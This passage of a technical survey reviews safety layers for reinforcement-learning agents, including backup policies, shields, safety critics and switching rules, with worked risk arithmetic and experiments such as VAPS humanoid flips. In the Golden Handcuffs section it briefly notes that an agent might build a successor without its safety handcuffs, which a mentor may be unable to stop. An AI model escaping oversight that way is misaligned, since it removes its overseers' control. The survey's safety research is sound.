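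P appears on both sides of the recursion, so there could be several solutions or none. Ascari and colleagues prove that there is exactly one if the option always ends within some fixed number of steps N. Suppose we start with any two guesses for P and apply the right-hand side k times to each. The original guesses then affect only runs longer than k steps, so the two results differ by at most the probability of such a run. When k reaches N, this probability is zero, so every guess leads to the same answer.

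A safety option that stands still until help arrives has no such N. If standing still is perfectly safe, the equation reduces to P = P, and any number solves it. An option that stops with constant probability 1/H at each step has no such N either, but the probability that it runs longer than k steps is (1 − 1/H)ᵏ, so the estimates still converge, although they may never be exact.

The safety critic learns P from observed steps, without a model of the environment. The correct value of P for an option doesn't depend on which policy selected it, so the critic for a fixed base option can learn from records of its past runs. To use these estimates, Ascari and colleagues multiply the probability of selecting each option by its safety, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent selects the base option 90 percent of the time and the safety option otherwise. If the base option is 50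 percent safe and the safety option is perfectly safe, the agent still selects the base option 82 percent of the time after the adjustment. The adjustment would change nothing if the agent always selected the base option, so a fixed base policy would need a cutoff on P.

The experiments used LogiCity, a simulated grid city, with four ready-made options that each drive to the next intersection in one direction. The agent learned which option to select. Half of the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians stood on the shortest route. The larger map also had a forbidden military zone. On the smaller map, the agent repeated its previous movement with probability 0.3 at each step, so turning or braking at the last moment could fail.

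The five baselines were learners with and without options, a learner with a one-step shield, a learner with a penalty for violations, and a learner that adjusted the weight of violations automatically. On the larger map, the critic that learned during the task cut violations by 83 percent compared with the automatic weighting, and the critic trained beforehand brought them close to zero. The agent with the one-step shield also had few violations there, but it never learned to reach the goal. Ascari and colleagues tried six penalty sizes on this map, and none produced an agent that reached the goal.

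All methods learned the task on the smaller map, so the comparison is fairer. Violations were 75 percent lower than with the one-step shield when the critic learned during the task, and 98 percent lower when the critic was trained beforehand. This supports looking ahead over a whole option when the agent cannot stop immediately. The experiment doesn't test a fixed base policy, because every agent was still learning which route to take.

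### Adding up the remaining risk

Even with a good critic and a good safety option, some harm gets through. Suppose the base option gets into danger in 10 percent of episodes, the switching rule misses 8 percent of these dangers, and the safety option fails in 5 percent of the cases it receives. Assume that every missed danger causes harm. The probability of harm per episode is

0.10 × (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05) = 0.0126

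or about 1.3 percent, down from 10 percent. Missed dangers account for 0.8 percentage points and failed rescues for the other 0.46. Even a perfect safety option would leave a risk of 0.8 percent, so in this case the engineer should improve the switching rule first.

False alarms can also cause harm. If the safety option takes over needlessly in a tenth of the harmless episodes and causes harm in 1 percent of those, the total rate of harm rises by 0.09 percentage points. This increase is small, but a safety option that drops a humanoid robot to the floor could do more damage.

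The 5 percent failure rate must be measured in the states where handoffs actually happen. A switching rule that detects danger later will probably also raise the failure rate, because it leaves the safety option less time to act. Over a hundred episodes, a risk of 1.26 percent per episode becomes a 72 percent probability of at least one harmful episode.

### How far a policy may depart from a safe one

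Sometimes an engineer has a slow policy with a good safety record and a faster one without a record. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, bound the risk of the faster policy by its distance from the slower one. They call the safe policy the "base policy", but here it plays the part of the safety policy, π_s. If the task policy π_b never gives any action more than α times the probability that π_s gives it, then over an episode of T steps

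ε_b ≤ ε_s · αᵀ

where ε_s and ε_b are the probabilities of a violation under the two policies.

The proof compares the probability of a whole run under both policies. The environment behaves the same way under each, so only the action probabilities differ. Each of the T actions can make a run at most α times as likely, so the whole run becomes at most αᵀ times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful runs gives the bound, which requires no model of the environment.

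The value of ε_s comes from test runs. If N independent runs contain no violation, the true rate is below ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. It takes 688 such runs to show a rate below 1 percent with 99.9 percent confidence. Cloete and colleagues used about 10,000 runs, allowed for the violations among them, and obtained ε_s = 0.009.

In one of their tests, an already trained task policy drove a simulated robot straight towards its goal without avoiding a hazard on the way. At each step, a program replaced this policy with the most similar one that stayed within the limit α. This method leaves the trained network unchanged but mixes the two policies continuously, so there is no handoff between them.

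With episodes of 21 steps, the bound on the violation rate rises from 0.9 percent at α = 1 to about 10 percent at α = 1.12 and reaches 100 percent near α = 1.25. Over this range, upper estimates of the violation rate from 1,000 test runs stayed around 2.5 percent, so the bound was far too pessimistic. Trips were only slightly faster at α = 1.12, averaging 13.7 steps instead of 14.0. At α = 100 they averaged 11.3 steps, but the average path crossed the hazard.

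Episode length is the main obstacle. Cloete and colleagues made the robot choose actions ten times less often to keep the number of steps, T, small. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a bound of 10 percent would require α to be about 1.0024, which would allow almost no change to the policy. The induction with R works for any number of steps, but it requires a model.

### A mentor that takes over when predicted value drops

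In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) return to switching by value and build pessimism into the values. Their agent starts without a model of its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights from what it observes. The safety option is one or more trusted mentors, who may be people or other policies.

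True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is large. Its predicted value V is a weighted average of future rewards, so V lies between −L and 1. A mentor chooses the action whenever V is −1 or lower. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, V is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. The mentor therefore takes over once q reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 2 percent for L = 99.

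New kinds of events raise q. Among the programs that the agent considers are some in which everything goes on as before until an event E first happens, and every reward after that is −L. Past experience cannot rule these programs out if E has never happened. They get more weight if E has a short description. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the reward-maximising policy will never be the first to cause E if

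L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. If no mentor ever causes E, the agent never does.

They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. Besides making safety handoffs, it lets mentors act at random times, with decreasing frequency, so that it can learn from them. The expected number of steps with a safety handoff over the agent's whole life is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where w is the initial weight of the true environment. The safety result requires a large L, but the limit on handoffs grows in proportion to L. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L has to be above 10³⁰ even without the constant.

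No computer can run this agent exactly, because it would have to consider all programs. Ebtekar and Cohen name other limits. The agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors could not. The mentors must stay safe even when they take over from states that another policy chose. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop. The guarantee holds only for an agent that keeps updating its beliefs, so it doesn't apply to a fixed network with an added value threshold.

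### What safety costs in performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not reduce what an agent can safely achieve. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest safe set. Any policy within ε of optimal in the filtered environment is then also within ε of the best policy that never causes harm, provided it runs with the same filter.

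The proof uses the fact that the filter leaves safe actions alone and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one. An agent that picks from all actions with the filter in place can therefore produce exactly the same outcomes as an agent that picks only from the safe actions, so the best achievable returns are equal. In the car experiments, policies trained with a filter matched or exceeded the final return of the comparison methods. A safety option that can only brake doesn't meet the assumption, because its R may be smaller than the largest safe set. Its filter may then block actions that the best safe policy would take.

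The theorem's safety claim covers any task policy, including one trained before the filter existed, but its optimality claim does not. Oh and colleagues note that a policy trained without its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions that the filter has to override. For example, a robot whose usual route crosses thin ice could get stuck at the edge, with the policy proposing the same step and the filter blocking it each time, even though a safe detour exists. If the filter had been in place during training, the robot could have learned to take the detour.

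The loss for a fixed base policy still has a simple bound. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the policy is optimal without the filter, and the filter intervenes in a fraction p of episodes. Episodes without an intervention earn what they did before, and the others lose at most 1 each, so the average return falls by at most p. The best safe policy cannot earn more than the unfiltered optimum, so the filtered policy's average return is within p of the best safe policy's. If the filter intervenes in 2 percent of episodes, the loss is at most 0.02. If the robot heads for the ice in every episode, p is 1 and the bound adds no information, since returns already lie between 0 and 1.

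## Simulations that add safety to a fixed policy

Even when a proof shows that a safety option keeps the agent in the recoverable set, only experiments can show how often the option has to intervene with a particular policy and how much of its task the agent still completes. In the most direct tests, researchers train the task policy first, then add the safety layer without changing the policy. Such tests are rarer than the number of papers on backup policies suggests. Many projects also train the task policy at some point, and their best-known results often come from that stage.

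### A rover and an insulin pump

The simulated rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture* had to reach a target in a field with 12 round obstacles. The neural controller trained for 5 million steps. The hand-written backup controller brakes to a stop, turns to a random safe heading and drives on.

At the full speed of 0.8 metres per second, the switching rule takes control from the neural controller if the proposed action would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The neural controller resumes only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which leaves room for several more steps before another handoff.

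In 10,000 runs from random starting points, 456 included a handoff to the backup. In those runs, the backup controlled the rover for 156 steps on average, which is longer than the average run of the initial neural controller on its own (139 steps).

The neural controller kept learning whenever the backup was in control, so these 10,000 runs don't test a fixed policy. At each of those steps, a program simulated what the neural controller would have done and penalised it heavily for unrecoverable actions, so it could learn from mistakes without carrying them out.

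A separate test ran the neural controller alone from 1,000 starting points and stopped each run at the first unrecoverable action. Before retraining, the controller reached the target 865 times, ran out of time 35 times and proposed an unrecoverable action 100 times. After about 71,000 updates, the numbers were 970, 22 and 8. A fixed controller would therefore have needed its backup in about 10 percent of runs, roughly twice the rate in the experiment with retraining. If the model is right, the backup keeps the rover safe with or without retraining, but retraining accounts for most of the decline in handoffs.

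The difference is larger in the second experiment, a simulated artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes. The neural controller chooses insulin doses, and the backup turns off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the controller, and it proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates it proposed none, and its average return was 2.9 times as high. If the controller had stayed fixed, every run would have included a handoff to the backup.

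In the artificial pancreas simulation, the recoverability check also omits high blood sugar. The safe range is 4 to 11 millimoles per litre, but the check covers only the lower limit. An insulin pump that stays off can never cause low blood sugar, so it passes the check even if the patient's blood sugar rises above 11.

### An instinct that learns to override

Engineers could write both of these backups because braking and turning off a pump are simple. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, instead trained a neural network to override a frozen policy. They trained a simulated agent to reach a goal on an empty floor, then froze its policy, placed 24 hazard zones on the floor and trained a second network, the instinct, to keep the agent out of them. The frozen policy helped train the instinct because it headed straight for the goal,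 which exposed the instinct to plenty of hazards.

The instinct receives the state and the policy's proposed action a_P. It outputs its own action a_I and a number m between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out

m · a_P + (1 − m) · a_I

At m = 1 the policy has full control, and at m = 0 the instinct does. Values in between mix the two actions, so there may be no clear point where control switches. A mixture can also be worse than either action, as when the policy steers left around a hazard, the instinct steers right, and the average of the two goes straight into it.

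The instinct's reward at each step is

(1 − 100h) · m · r · 15

where h is 1 inside a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere, and r is the agent's progress towards the goal. Since m multiplies everything, the instinct earns most on safe steps when it leaves the policy alone. With m = 1 and progress of 0.01, a safe step earns 0.15 and a step in a hazard zone costs 14.85. However, the formula has an odd consequence. If the agent is in a hazard zone and moves away from the goal by 0.01, the two minus signs cancel and the instinct gains 14.85. It also receives exactly zero at m = 0, whether or not the agent is in a hazard zone.

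Training the instinct took 300 rounds of about 215 episodes, or roughly 65 million steps. Grbic and Risi show one sequence of images in which the frozen policy crosses a hazard zone, and another in which the same policy avoids the hazards with the instinct's help. They took their measurements in the next stage, where they kept the instinct fixed and used it to protect a new, randomly initialised policy as it learned other tasks. In the button-pressing task, the median number of collisions over a whole training run was 608, far fewer than without an instinct, while the final task reward was slightly lower. This is good evidence that an instinct can protect a learner, but we can infer little from it about how much safety the instinct added to the original frozen policy.

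### Paying for each intervention

An override network needs a reason not to take over all the time. In the instinct's reward, this reason is the factor m. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, use an explicit price. Their safety agent chooses when to take over from a task agent and what to do once it has control, and it pays a fixed cost c for every step on which it acts. It maximises the expected value of

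Σ γᵗ · (−Lₜ − c · iₜ)

where Lₜ is the cost of safety violations at step t, and iₜ is 1 if the safety agent acts and 0 otherwise. Task reward doesn't appear in this sum, so the safety agent never accepts a violation for the sake of the task. It lets a risky action go ahead only if intervening would cost more than the violations that the intervention is expected to prevent.

The safety agent sees the proposed action before deciding. Let Q_wait be its expected future value if the proposed action goes ahead, and Q_act its value if it takes over now and pays c. Mguni and colleagues prove that the best rule is to take over when

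Q_act ≥ Q_wait

They call this an obstacle condition, a term from the mathematics of optimal stopping. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 100 and c is 5. If a single intervention is enough, the safety agent should intervene whenever doing so lowers the probability of a violation by at least 5 percentage points.

They also prove that, for any given task policy, repeatedly updating the values with this rule converges to the best achievable values for the safety agent. The proof is similar to the usual one for value functions. Each update shrinks the distance between any two estimates by at least the factor γ, so all starting estimates converge to the same values. The theorem assumes that the task policy doesn't change, which is true of a fixed base policy but not of one that is still learning, because learning changes the problem from one update to the next.

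A per-step penalty for intervening can lead the safety agent to allow a violation when the danger doesn't pass. For example, suppose the vehicle stops in front of a wall while its base policy keeps trying to drive forward. With γ = 0.99 and c = 5, holding the vehicle there forever adds up to a discounted penalty of 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500, while the penalty for a crash is at most 100. A safety agent that follows the obstacle condition would therefore allow the crash. To avoid this, the engineer could penalize only the handoff instead of every step, or make the penalty for violations much larger.

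Mguni and colleagues found that learning the values and the takeover rule together was unstable. They therefore trained the decision to intervene as a separate policy with a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC). The rule they tested approximates the one in the theorem.

The main test of an existing policy uses a network of one-way paths. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and each step carries a penalty of 5. The shortest route passes through an unsafe zone, where each node has a 0.5 probability of causing a violation, with a penalty of 100. The best safe route gives a total reward of 70. Because the agent can't turn back, it has to choose a safe route before it reaches the zone.

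In one version, the task agent was Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, without accounting for the unsafe zone. The safety agent learned to correct it within 70,000 training steps, and the pair clearly outperformed six standard learning methods, which kept taking the dangerous route. But the pair did almost as well when the task agent learned from scratch alongside the safety agent, so the ready-made planner added little here.

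Dijkstra's algorithm is also an unusually convenient base policy because it computes the shortest path from wherever an intervention leaves the agent, whereas a neural network might perform badly in a state it never visited during training.

In another version, Mguni and colleagues trained a SAC policy on task reward alone, which made it unsafe, and then used it as the task agent. The combination solved the problem safely and quickly. They don't state whether the SAC policy's weights stayed fixed, although their algorithm updates only the safety agent's policies. The planner is therefore the clearer test of a fixed policy. In their lunar lander and frozen lake experiments, they trained both agents together, so those experiments don't test a fixed policy.

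### What came after

Much of the later work trains the task policy with its safety layer in place. One of the pendulum experiments in *Neural Simplex Architecture* shows a risk of this approach. During training, a backup replaced unrecoverable actions, and the policy learned only from the replacements. When tested without the backup, the policy proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. A policy penalized for such actions proposed none.

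*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains each task policy with the same filter it will use when deployed, so that the policy learns strategies that cause fewer unnecessary overrides. *RECREG* (2026) also accounts for safety in the task policy's learning rule, because a policy that maximises only task reward can keep working against its backup.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a trained policy with a fallback controller that reliably reaches a goal region and stays there. Neither is trained further. At each step, a program chooses between them using a random number and the value estimate that came with the trained policy. The random number lets the engineer trade performance against the certainty of reaching the goal. The choice requires no model of the environment and only one neural network evaluation.

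Malaniya and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the combination still reaches the goal region. In four simulated environments, it did so in every observed run. This addresses a problem that the safety proofs leave open, which is that a vehicle could avoid damage but never finish its trip. However, the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent safety violations on the way, so a robot could hit a pedestrian and still satisfy the guarantee by reaching the goal.

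### Moving a shield to a larger power grid

A safety layer that works with one policy in one environment may fail in another. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained policies on a small simulated electricity grid and moved them to a larger one without retraining. The policies could disconnect a line or do nothing. Before each action, a shield that needed no training simulated the next step. If any line would carry more than 98 percent of its limit, the shield replaced the action with doing nothing.

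On the small grid under normal conditions, the shield lengthened the average episode from 164 to 188 steps, out of a maximum of 200, and raised the average reward by 32 percent. Here the shield improved task performance because an episode ends when the grid collapses.

A second test cut one of the lines. The same kind of policy lasted 50 steps on average without the shield and 158 with it. With the shield, the average peak load was still 114 percent of the limit, compared with 121 percent without it. The safety option was to do nothing, which cannot relieve a line that is already overloaded. In terms of the earlier induction, the outage had probably moved the grid out of this option's recoverable set, and a better check would not have helped.

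A two-level policy, which chose broader goals for the layout of the grid, lasted all 200 steps after the outage and kept the average peak load at 85 percent. The shield replaced only one of its actions every four episodes, so this result must be due mostly to the policy.

On the large grid, the two-level policy with a shield again survived all 200 steps, although neither part had been adapted to that grid. Malik interprets this as evidence that the architecture generalises. However, the simple policy without a shield also survived all 200 steps with nearly the same peak load (88 percent compared with 87), so the large grid was apparently not dangerous enough to test whether the shield improves survival. The shield did reduce the two-level policy's peak load from 98 to 87 percent, but it had to replace about 12 actions per episode.

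The shield transfers easily between grids because it uses the new grid's simulator to predict what will happen. A real operator would need an equally good model, which Malik lists as a limitation. The manuscript still contains a note to insert its figures, so the results deserve some caution.

### A learned critic in front of robot policies

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, contains the most detailed recent test of a frozen policy. Chen and Nan treat the policy as a black box that might come from another company. A safety critic estimates the risk of a collision and, separately, a cost for getting dangerously close. Its inputs are a few local quantities, such as the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle and the speed of approach.

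The critic first learned from recorded simulations, including some with deliberate collisions, because a competent task policy alone would have provided too few examples of danger. The critic and a recovery policy then trained alongside the frozen policy for 100,000 steps in two mazes and 200,000 steps in each of two robot-arm tasks.

At each step, the program goes through the following tests:

1. If the robot isn't moving towards the nearest obstacle, it carries out the proposed action.
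2. If the estimated collision risk is high and the obstacle is very close, the recovery policy takes over.
3. If the risk is lower but still worrying, or if the critic's two networks disagree, the program searches for a safer action near the proposed one. It uses the new action only if this lowers the estimated collision risk.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the proposed action.

Only the second test leads to a handoff between options. The third keeps the task policy in charge and modifies its action.

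| Task | Episodes with a collision, policy alone | With safety layer | Task success, policy alone | With safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7% | 29.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Large maze | 65.3% | 41.3% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| Reaching past two plates | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving an object past a wall | 94.0% | 13.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% |

The collision rate fell in every task, with little loss of task success. Success rose in the wall task because, without the safety layer, the frozen policy sometimes got stuck against the wall until time ran out. Out of 150 starting positions, the safety layer turned eight failures into successes and caused no new failures. The results in the two mazes are less encouraging, since between a quarter and half of the episodes still included a collision.

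The layer changed the robot's behaviour considerably, even though the policy's parameters were fixed. In the wall task, it corrected an average of 15.8 actions per episode and replaced another 10.8 with recovery actions. Episodes lasted about 66 steps, so the layer changed roughly 40 percent of the policy's actions.

Adding small corrections to the recovery policy increased the number of collision-free wall episodes from 108 to 130 out of 150, with the same task success. Early corrections also reduced recovery actions from 12.6 to 10.8 per episode.

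Chen and Nan compared their method with Recovery RL, which switches to a recovery policy at a single risk threshold. On the wall task with a threshold of 0.5, the robot collided in only 6 percent of episodes but never completed the task. With a threshold of 0.8, it completed the task in 92 percent of episodes and collided in 97 percent. A badly chosen switching rule can thus make a safety option fail to prevent collisions or stop the robot from completing its task. In the large maze, Recovery RL increased the share of episodes with a collision from 65 to 69 percent.

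A simple baseline without a learned critic did better. It sampled actions near the proposed one and scored them by progress and distance from the walls. In the mazes, 39 and 50 percent of its episodes had a collision, more than with the learned layer. But its average number of collisions per episode was slightly lower in the medium maze and clearly lower in the large one (7.6 compared with 10.6). When a robot can measure distances reliably, a hand-written rule may provide much of the benefit.

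The collision rate of zero reported for the reaching task is hard to interpret because the thesis's definition of a collision doesn't match its other figures. Chen and Nan define a collision as coming within 20 millimetres of an obstacle, but they report an average minimum clearance of 13.2 millimetres for the protected robot. If no episode had a collision, this average should be above 20 millimetres. The recovery policy also takes over only when the clearance is below 20 millimetres, which is already a collision by the thesis's definition. The clearance did improve from 3.9 millimetres, so the layer probably helped.

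The layer kept some of its effect in conditions it hadn't trained on. When Chen and Nan added a narrow wall to the large maze, the layer reduced the collision rate from 70 to 44 percent. When they pushed the robot towards danger for five steps, the layer reduced the rate only from 78 to 66 percent. The layer had no control over the robot during the push and could only help it escape afterwards.

They also describe a problem with letting the critic learn while it is in use. If the critic correctly recognises a dangerous state, the layer intervenes, and nothing bad happens, the record shows a dangerous state followed by a safe outcome. After many such records, the critic may learn that the state was harmless, and the layer may stop intervening. A similar problem occurs in medicine, where the patients who receive a treatment are often the sickest, which can distort estimates of both the illness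 and the treatment. To limit this effect, an engineer can freeze the critic before deployment, or record separately what would probably have happened without the intervention.

### What simulation leaves out

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what counts as harm. Grbic and Risi's agent has a separate set of sensors just for hazard zones. Mguni and colleagues' method receives the cost of each violation from the environment, and the rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture* met the same obstacles in training and testing. A safety layer can do very well under these conditions and still miss hazards that the programmers left out of the simulator, such as a glass door, a loose cable or a child who runs into the road, because the simulator cannot test for them.

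In simulation, a safety layer can also fail as often as it needs to while it learns. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained recovery policies on two simulated four-legged robots, for 3 million steps on Ant and 10 million on a model of the commercial Go1. *SEVI* (2026) considers it undesirable to learn recovery by trial and error on a physical robot, because recovery happens close to failure, where a bad action can break something.

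The Ant's recovery policy was still unreliable after millions of steps. The researchers kept it on purpose because their method is meant to work with whatever recovery controller is available. They had tested it from randomised starting positions that were always face up. A task policy that is still learning may also flip the robot onto its face, so real handoffs may be harder than the test.

Some safety layers still work outside the simulator. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand in simulation to turn and shift objects into requested positions. They froze this policy and trained a filter, also in simulation, that corrects the hand's movements to prevent drops. A single setting controls how strongly the filter intervenes. They then tested the policy and filter on a real hand for 13.3 hours, with 4,800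 requested positions.

When a motion-capture system tracked the object, the filter reduced the number of drops from 16 to 4, while the share of positions reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. If each combination of policy and filter received a quarter of the requests, the filter prevented 12 drops, but the hand reached about 44 fewer positions. That is a good trade for a fragile object and perhaps a bad one for an object that can survive a fall. With only a depth camera on the wrist, the same kind of filter reduced drops from 88 to 46, which is still more than the 16 drops with motion capture and no filter.

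## Layering compared with retraining

An engineer who leaves the task policy unchanged avoids retraining it, but still has to build a safety option and a switching rule, run them at every step, and accept that false alarms will end some attempts that would have succeeded. Retraining also has drawbacks, some of which appear only afterwards, when the new policy behaves differently in situations unrelated to safety.

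### The costs on each side

Some safety options need no training, such as a rule that brakes a rover or turns off an insulin pump, while others are a second training project, such as the G1's protective falling policy, which took 280 GPU-hours. A learned switching rule also needs examples of failure, which someone usually has to cause on purpose in a simulator.

Retraining needs the original simulator, reward and data, or good replacements for them. The engineer also has to express safety as a penalty and choose its weight. If the weight is too small, the policy still causes the harm, and if it is too large, the policy may stop attempting the task. Nobody knows the right weight in advance, so the engineer has to train a policy for each candidate, and none may work. None of the six penalty sizes that Ascari and colleagues tried on their larger map worked.

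Once both systems exist, the comparison depends mostly on harm prevented and success lost. Suppose a safety layer lowers the rate of harm by h per attempt and the rate of success by s. If an incident costs D and a completed task is worth W, the layer is worth running when

h · D > s · W

A study of humanoid flips from October 2026 measured h and s for a safety layer and for retraining on the same simulated robot.

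### Three policies for one flip

Ju and colleagues call their method Viability-Aware Policy Selection, or VAPS. The base option is a fixed policy that copies a recorded flip lasting one to two seconds. Each training episode ended as soon as the robot strayed from the recording, so the policy was never trained in the situations where it most needs help.

VAPS adds two safety options. The abort policy abandons the flip and tries to land the robot on both feet. The protective-fall policy lets the robot fall but shields its head and hands. To train both, Ju and colleagues ran the frozen flip policy in simulation under random disturbances, saved the simulator's state at many moments, and started the two policies from those states, with an emphasis on the flight and landing phases.

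The two backups suit situations of different severity. Under the strongest disturbances, the flip policy alone completed 15 percent of its flips. From the states at handoff, the abort policy brought the robot to a stand 62 percent of the time, and the protective-fall policy kept the head off the ground 96 percent of the time.

A separate predictor for the flip policy and another for the abort policy estimate what Ju and colleagues call viability:

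V(s) = the probability that, if this policy runs from state s, only the feet touch the ground during the next H steps

Ju and colleagues used H = 50, which is one second at 50 steps per second. Each predictor reads the 20 most recent observations, and its training penalizes errors about the near future more heavily. They defined failure as ground contact because the robot often survives a large deviation from the recorded movement.

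At every step, a program applies the following rule:

1. If the flip policy's viability is above 0.2, the flip continues.
2. Otherwise, if the abort policy's viability is above 0.87, the abort policy takes over.
3. Otherwise, the protective-fall policy takes over.

Control only moves down this list during a flip. If an abort starts to go wrong, the robot can switch to a protective fall, but it never resumes the flip. This rules out rapid switching, and little is lost because a flip is so short. The threshold for the abort policy is much higher because a failed abort can leave the robot falling in a bad position.

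The predictors also had to learn from the right states, so Ju and colleagues started each policy's training runs from the states in which that policy takes control in use. They found that matching these states affected the switching decision more than the network's architecture, history length and choice of sensors combined. A mismatch between the starting states in training and in use can also ruin a safety option, and it mattered just as much for the switching rule.

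The VAPS flip predictor detected 91.7 percent of falls and gave 0.42 seconds of warning on average. Several versions of the kind of predictor that Meng and colleagues used for walking, retrained on the same flips, detected at most 85.8 percent and gave at most 0.32 seconds. The extra tenth of a second is a substantial gain because a flip is so short.

### What the layer bought

The main test simulated the Unitree G1 doing a front flip under random disturbances. The table also includes two attempts to replace the whole system with a single network.

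| Controller | Flips completed | Head contact | Hand contact | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip policy alone | 62.1% | 27.7% | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| With abort policy only | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| With protective fall only | 59.6% | 2.0% | 11.8% | 40.4% |
| Full VAPS | 59.6% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 26.1% |
| Best retrained policy | 61.9% | 24.0% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Distilled network with least head contact | 56.3% | 10.1% | 39.7% | 42.3% |

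VAPS reduced head contact by 26.1 percentage points and completed flips by 2.5 points, so it prevented about ten head strikes for each flip lost. By the inequality above, VAPS is worth running if the harm from a head strike is more than about a tenth of the value of a completed flip. A strike can damage the cameras in the head, so this condition is easy to meet.

Ju and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 so that at most 1 percent of stable validation runs would trigger a handoff, but in the main test VAPS still gave up about 4 percent of the flips that the policy would have completed. A false-alarm rate measured on stable runs can therefore understate the loss under disturbances. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 removed the loss, and head contact was then 4.6 percent, still far below the flip policy's 27.7 percent.

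Full VAPS isn't the best on every measure. The robot fell in 7.4 percent of attempts with the abort policy as its only backup and in 26.1 percent with full VAPS, because the strict threshold of 0.87 sends many robots that could have recovered into a protective fall. Someone who cares more about protecting the robot's whole body than its head might prefer the simpler version.

Results were similar for the side flip on another humanoid, the LimX Oli. Head contact fell from 15.5 to 1.1 percent in simulation, and completed flips fell from 80.7 to 79.2 percent. The extra computation was small. At a handoff, the policy and both predictors together took 0.29 milliseconds on one processor core, or 1.45 percent of the time available for a step.

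### Why a single network did worse

Ju and colleagues took the alternative seriously, since three policies, two predictors and a switching rule are a lot of machinery. Their first single network trained on the flip reward minus a weighted penalty for damage:

reward = flip reward − λ · (head + hand + joint + torque penalties)

They also let episodes continue after a flip had failed, so that the network could learn to fall well. When they trained it from scratch, it either cut the flip short without turning over or did not flip at all. They then trained the finished flip policy further, which is what an engineer would probably do to retrain a deployed policy. They tried eight values of λ with five training runs each. The best setting kept nearly all of the successes but reduced head contact only from 27.7 to 24.0 percent. Larger penalties made training unstable.

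The second approach was distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing system. The teacher was an idealised version of VAPS. Whenever the flip was in danger, a program simulated what would happen under each policy and chose one that succeeded. The basic student still struck its head in 23.1 percent of attempts. Only 12.7 percent of its training examples from after the handoff showed a protective fall, so Ju and colleagues added more of these examples, along with states that the student had reached. Head contact then fell to 10.1 percent, but the student had not learned when to stop flipping, and it completed fewer flips and fell more often than the original policy.

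These comparisons favour layering, but they have limitations. Ju and colleagues developed both VAPS and the methods it was compared with. The retrained network received only the current observation, while the VAPS predictors received the last 0.4 seconds. Memory is probably not the main reason VAPS did better, because distilled networks with memory did no better than the best one without it. The penalty used in retraining was also based on what makes a good fall and left out the controlled landing, which Ju and colleagues considered a conflicting aim. A better reward might have closed some of the gap, but finding one would be part of the work of retraining.

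### What VAPS still had to train

VAPS left the flip policy unchanged, but Ju and colleagues still had to train two more policies and two predictors. All four depended on a simulator that can save a robot's state in mid-air and restart from it under different policies, which shows what each policy would have done from exactly the same state. Nobody can restart a physical robot this way, and each failed attempt might break it. The method doesn't need the flip policy's original reward or data, but it needs a simulator good enough to run that policy thousands of times.

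Some of this work carries over to a new policy. Ju and colleagues retrained the flip policy from scratch, saved 16 versions along the way, and placed VAPS around each of them. Only the flip predictor needed retraining. VAPS protected the head at every stage and preserved each version's success, so a team could use it to protect a robot while testing unfinished policies. But all 16 versions were learning the same flip. A policy for a different movement would hand over control in different states, so the backups might need retraining too.

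The hardware trials used the LimX Oli. In 13 side flips, the flip predictor flagged all five failures and none of the eight successes. When an operator triggered the handoffs manually, the abort policy brought the robot to a stand in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective-fall policy protected the head and hands in 12 of 16.

Ju and colleagues then ran the full system 18 times, with the flip threshold raised to 0.3 to provoke more handoffs. The policy in control at the end achieved its aim in 15 trials. The system switched away from the flip policy in 16 trials, so they test the backups rather than the rate of false alarms. With so few trials, the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60 to 96 percent. Even so, a backup that works most of the time is a clear improvement for a robot that is already failing in mid-air.

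### What joint training gains

A fixed task policy can't learn from its handoffs to the safety option, so it may keep running into the same dangers. Training the two together lets the task policy learn from those handoffs, and can also keep the agent safer during training.

Safe Option-Critic shows how far such training can reach inside an option. At each step, the agent compares the value it predicted with the reward it received plus its new prediction. The difference is the temporal-difference error, δ. Jain and colleagues trained options to maximise

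Q(s, o) − ψ · E[δ²]

where ψ sets how strongly the agent avoids surprises. In one test, they added slippery cells to the four-room grid. Each slippery cell gave a random reward between −15 and 15, which averages zero, the same as an ordinary cell. An agent that cares only about expected reward has no reason to avoid them, and the ordinary agent walked straight through. With ψ = 0.05, the agent went around.

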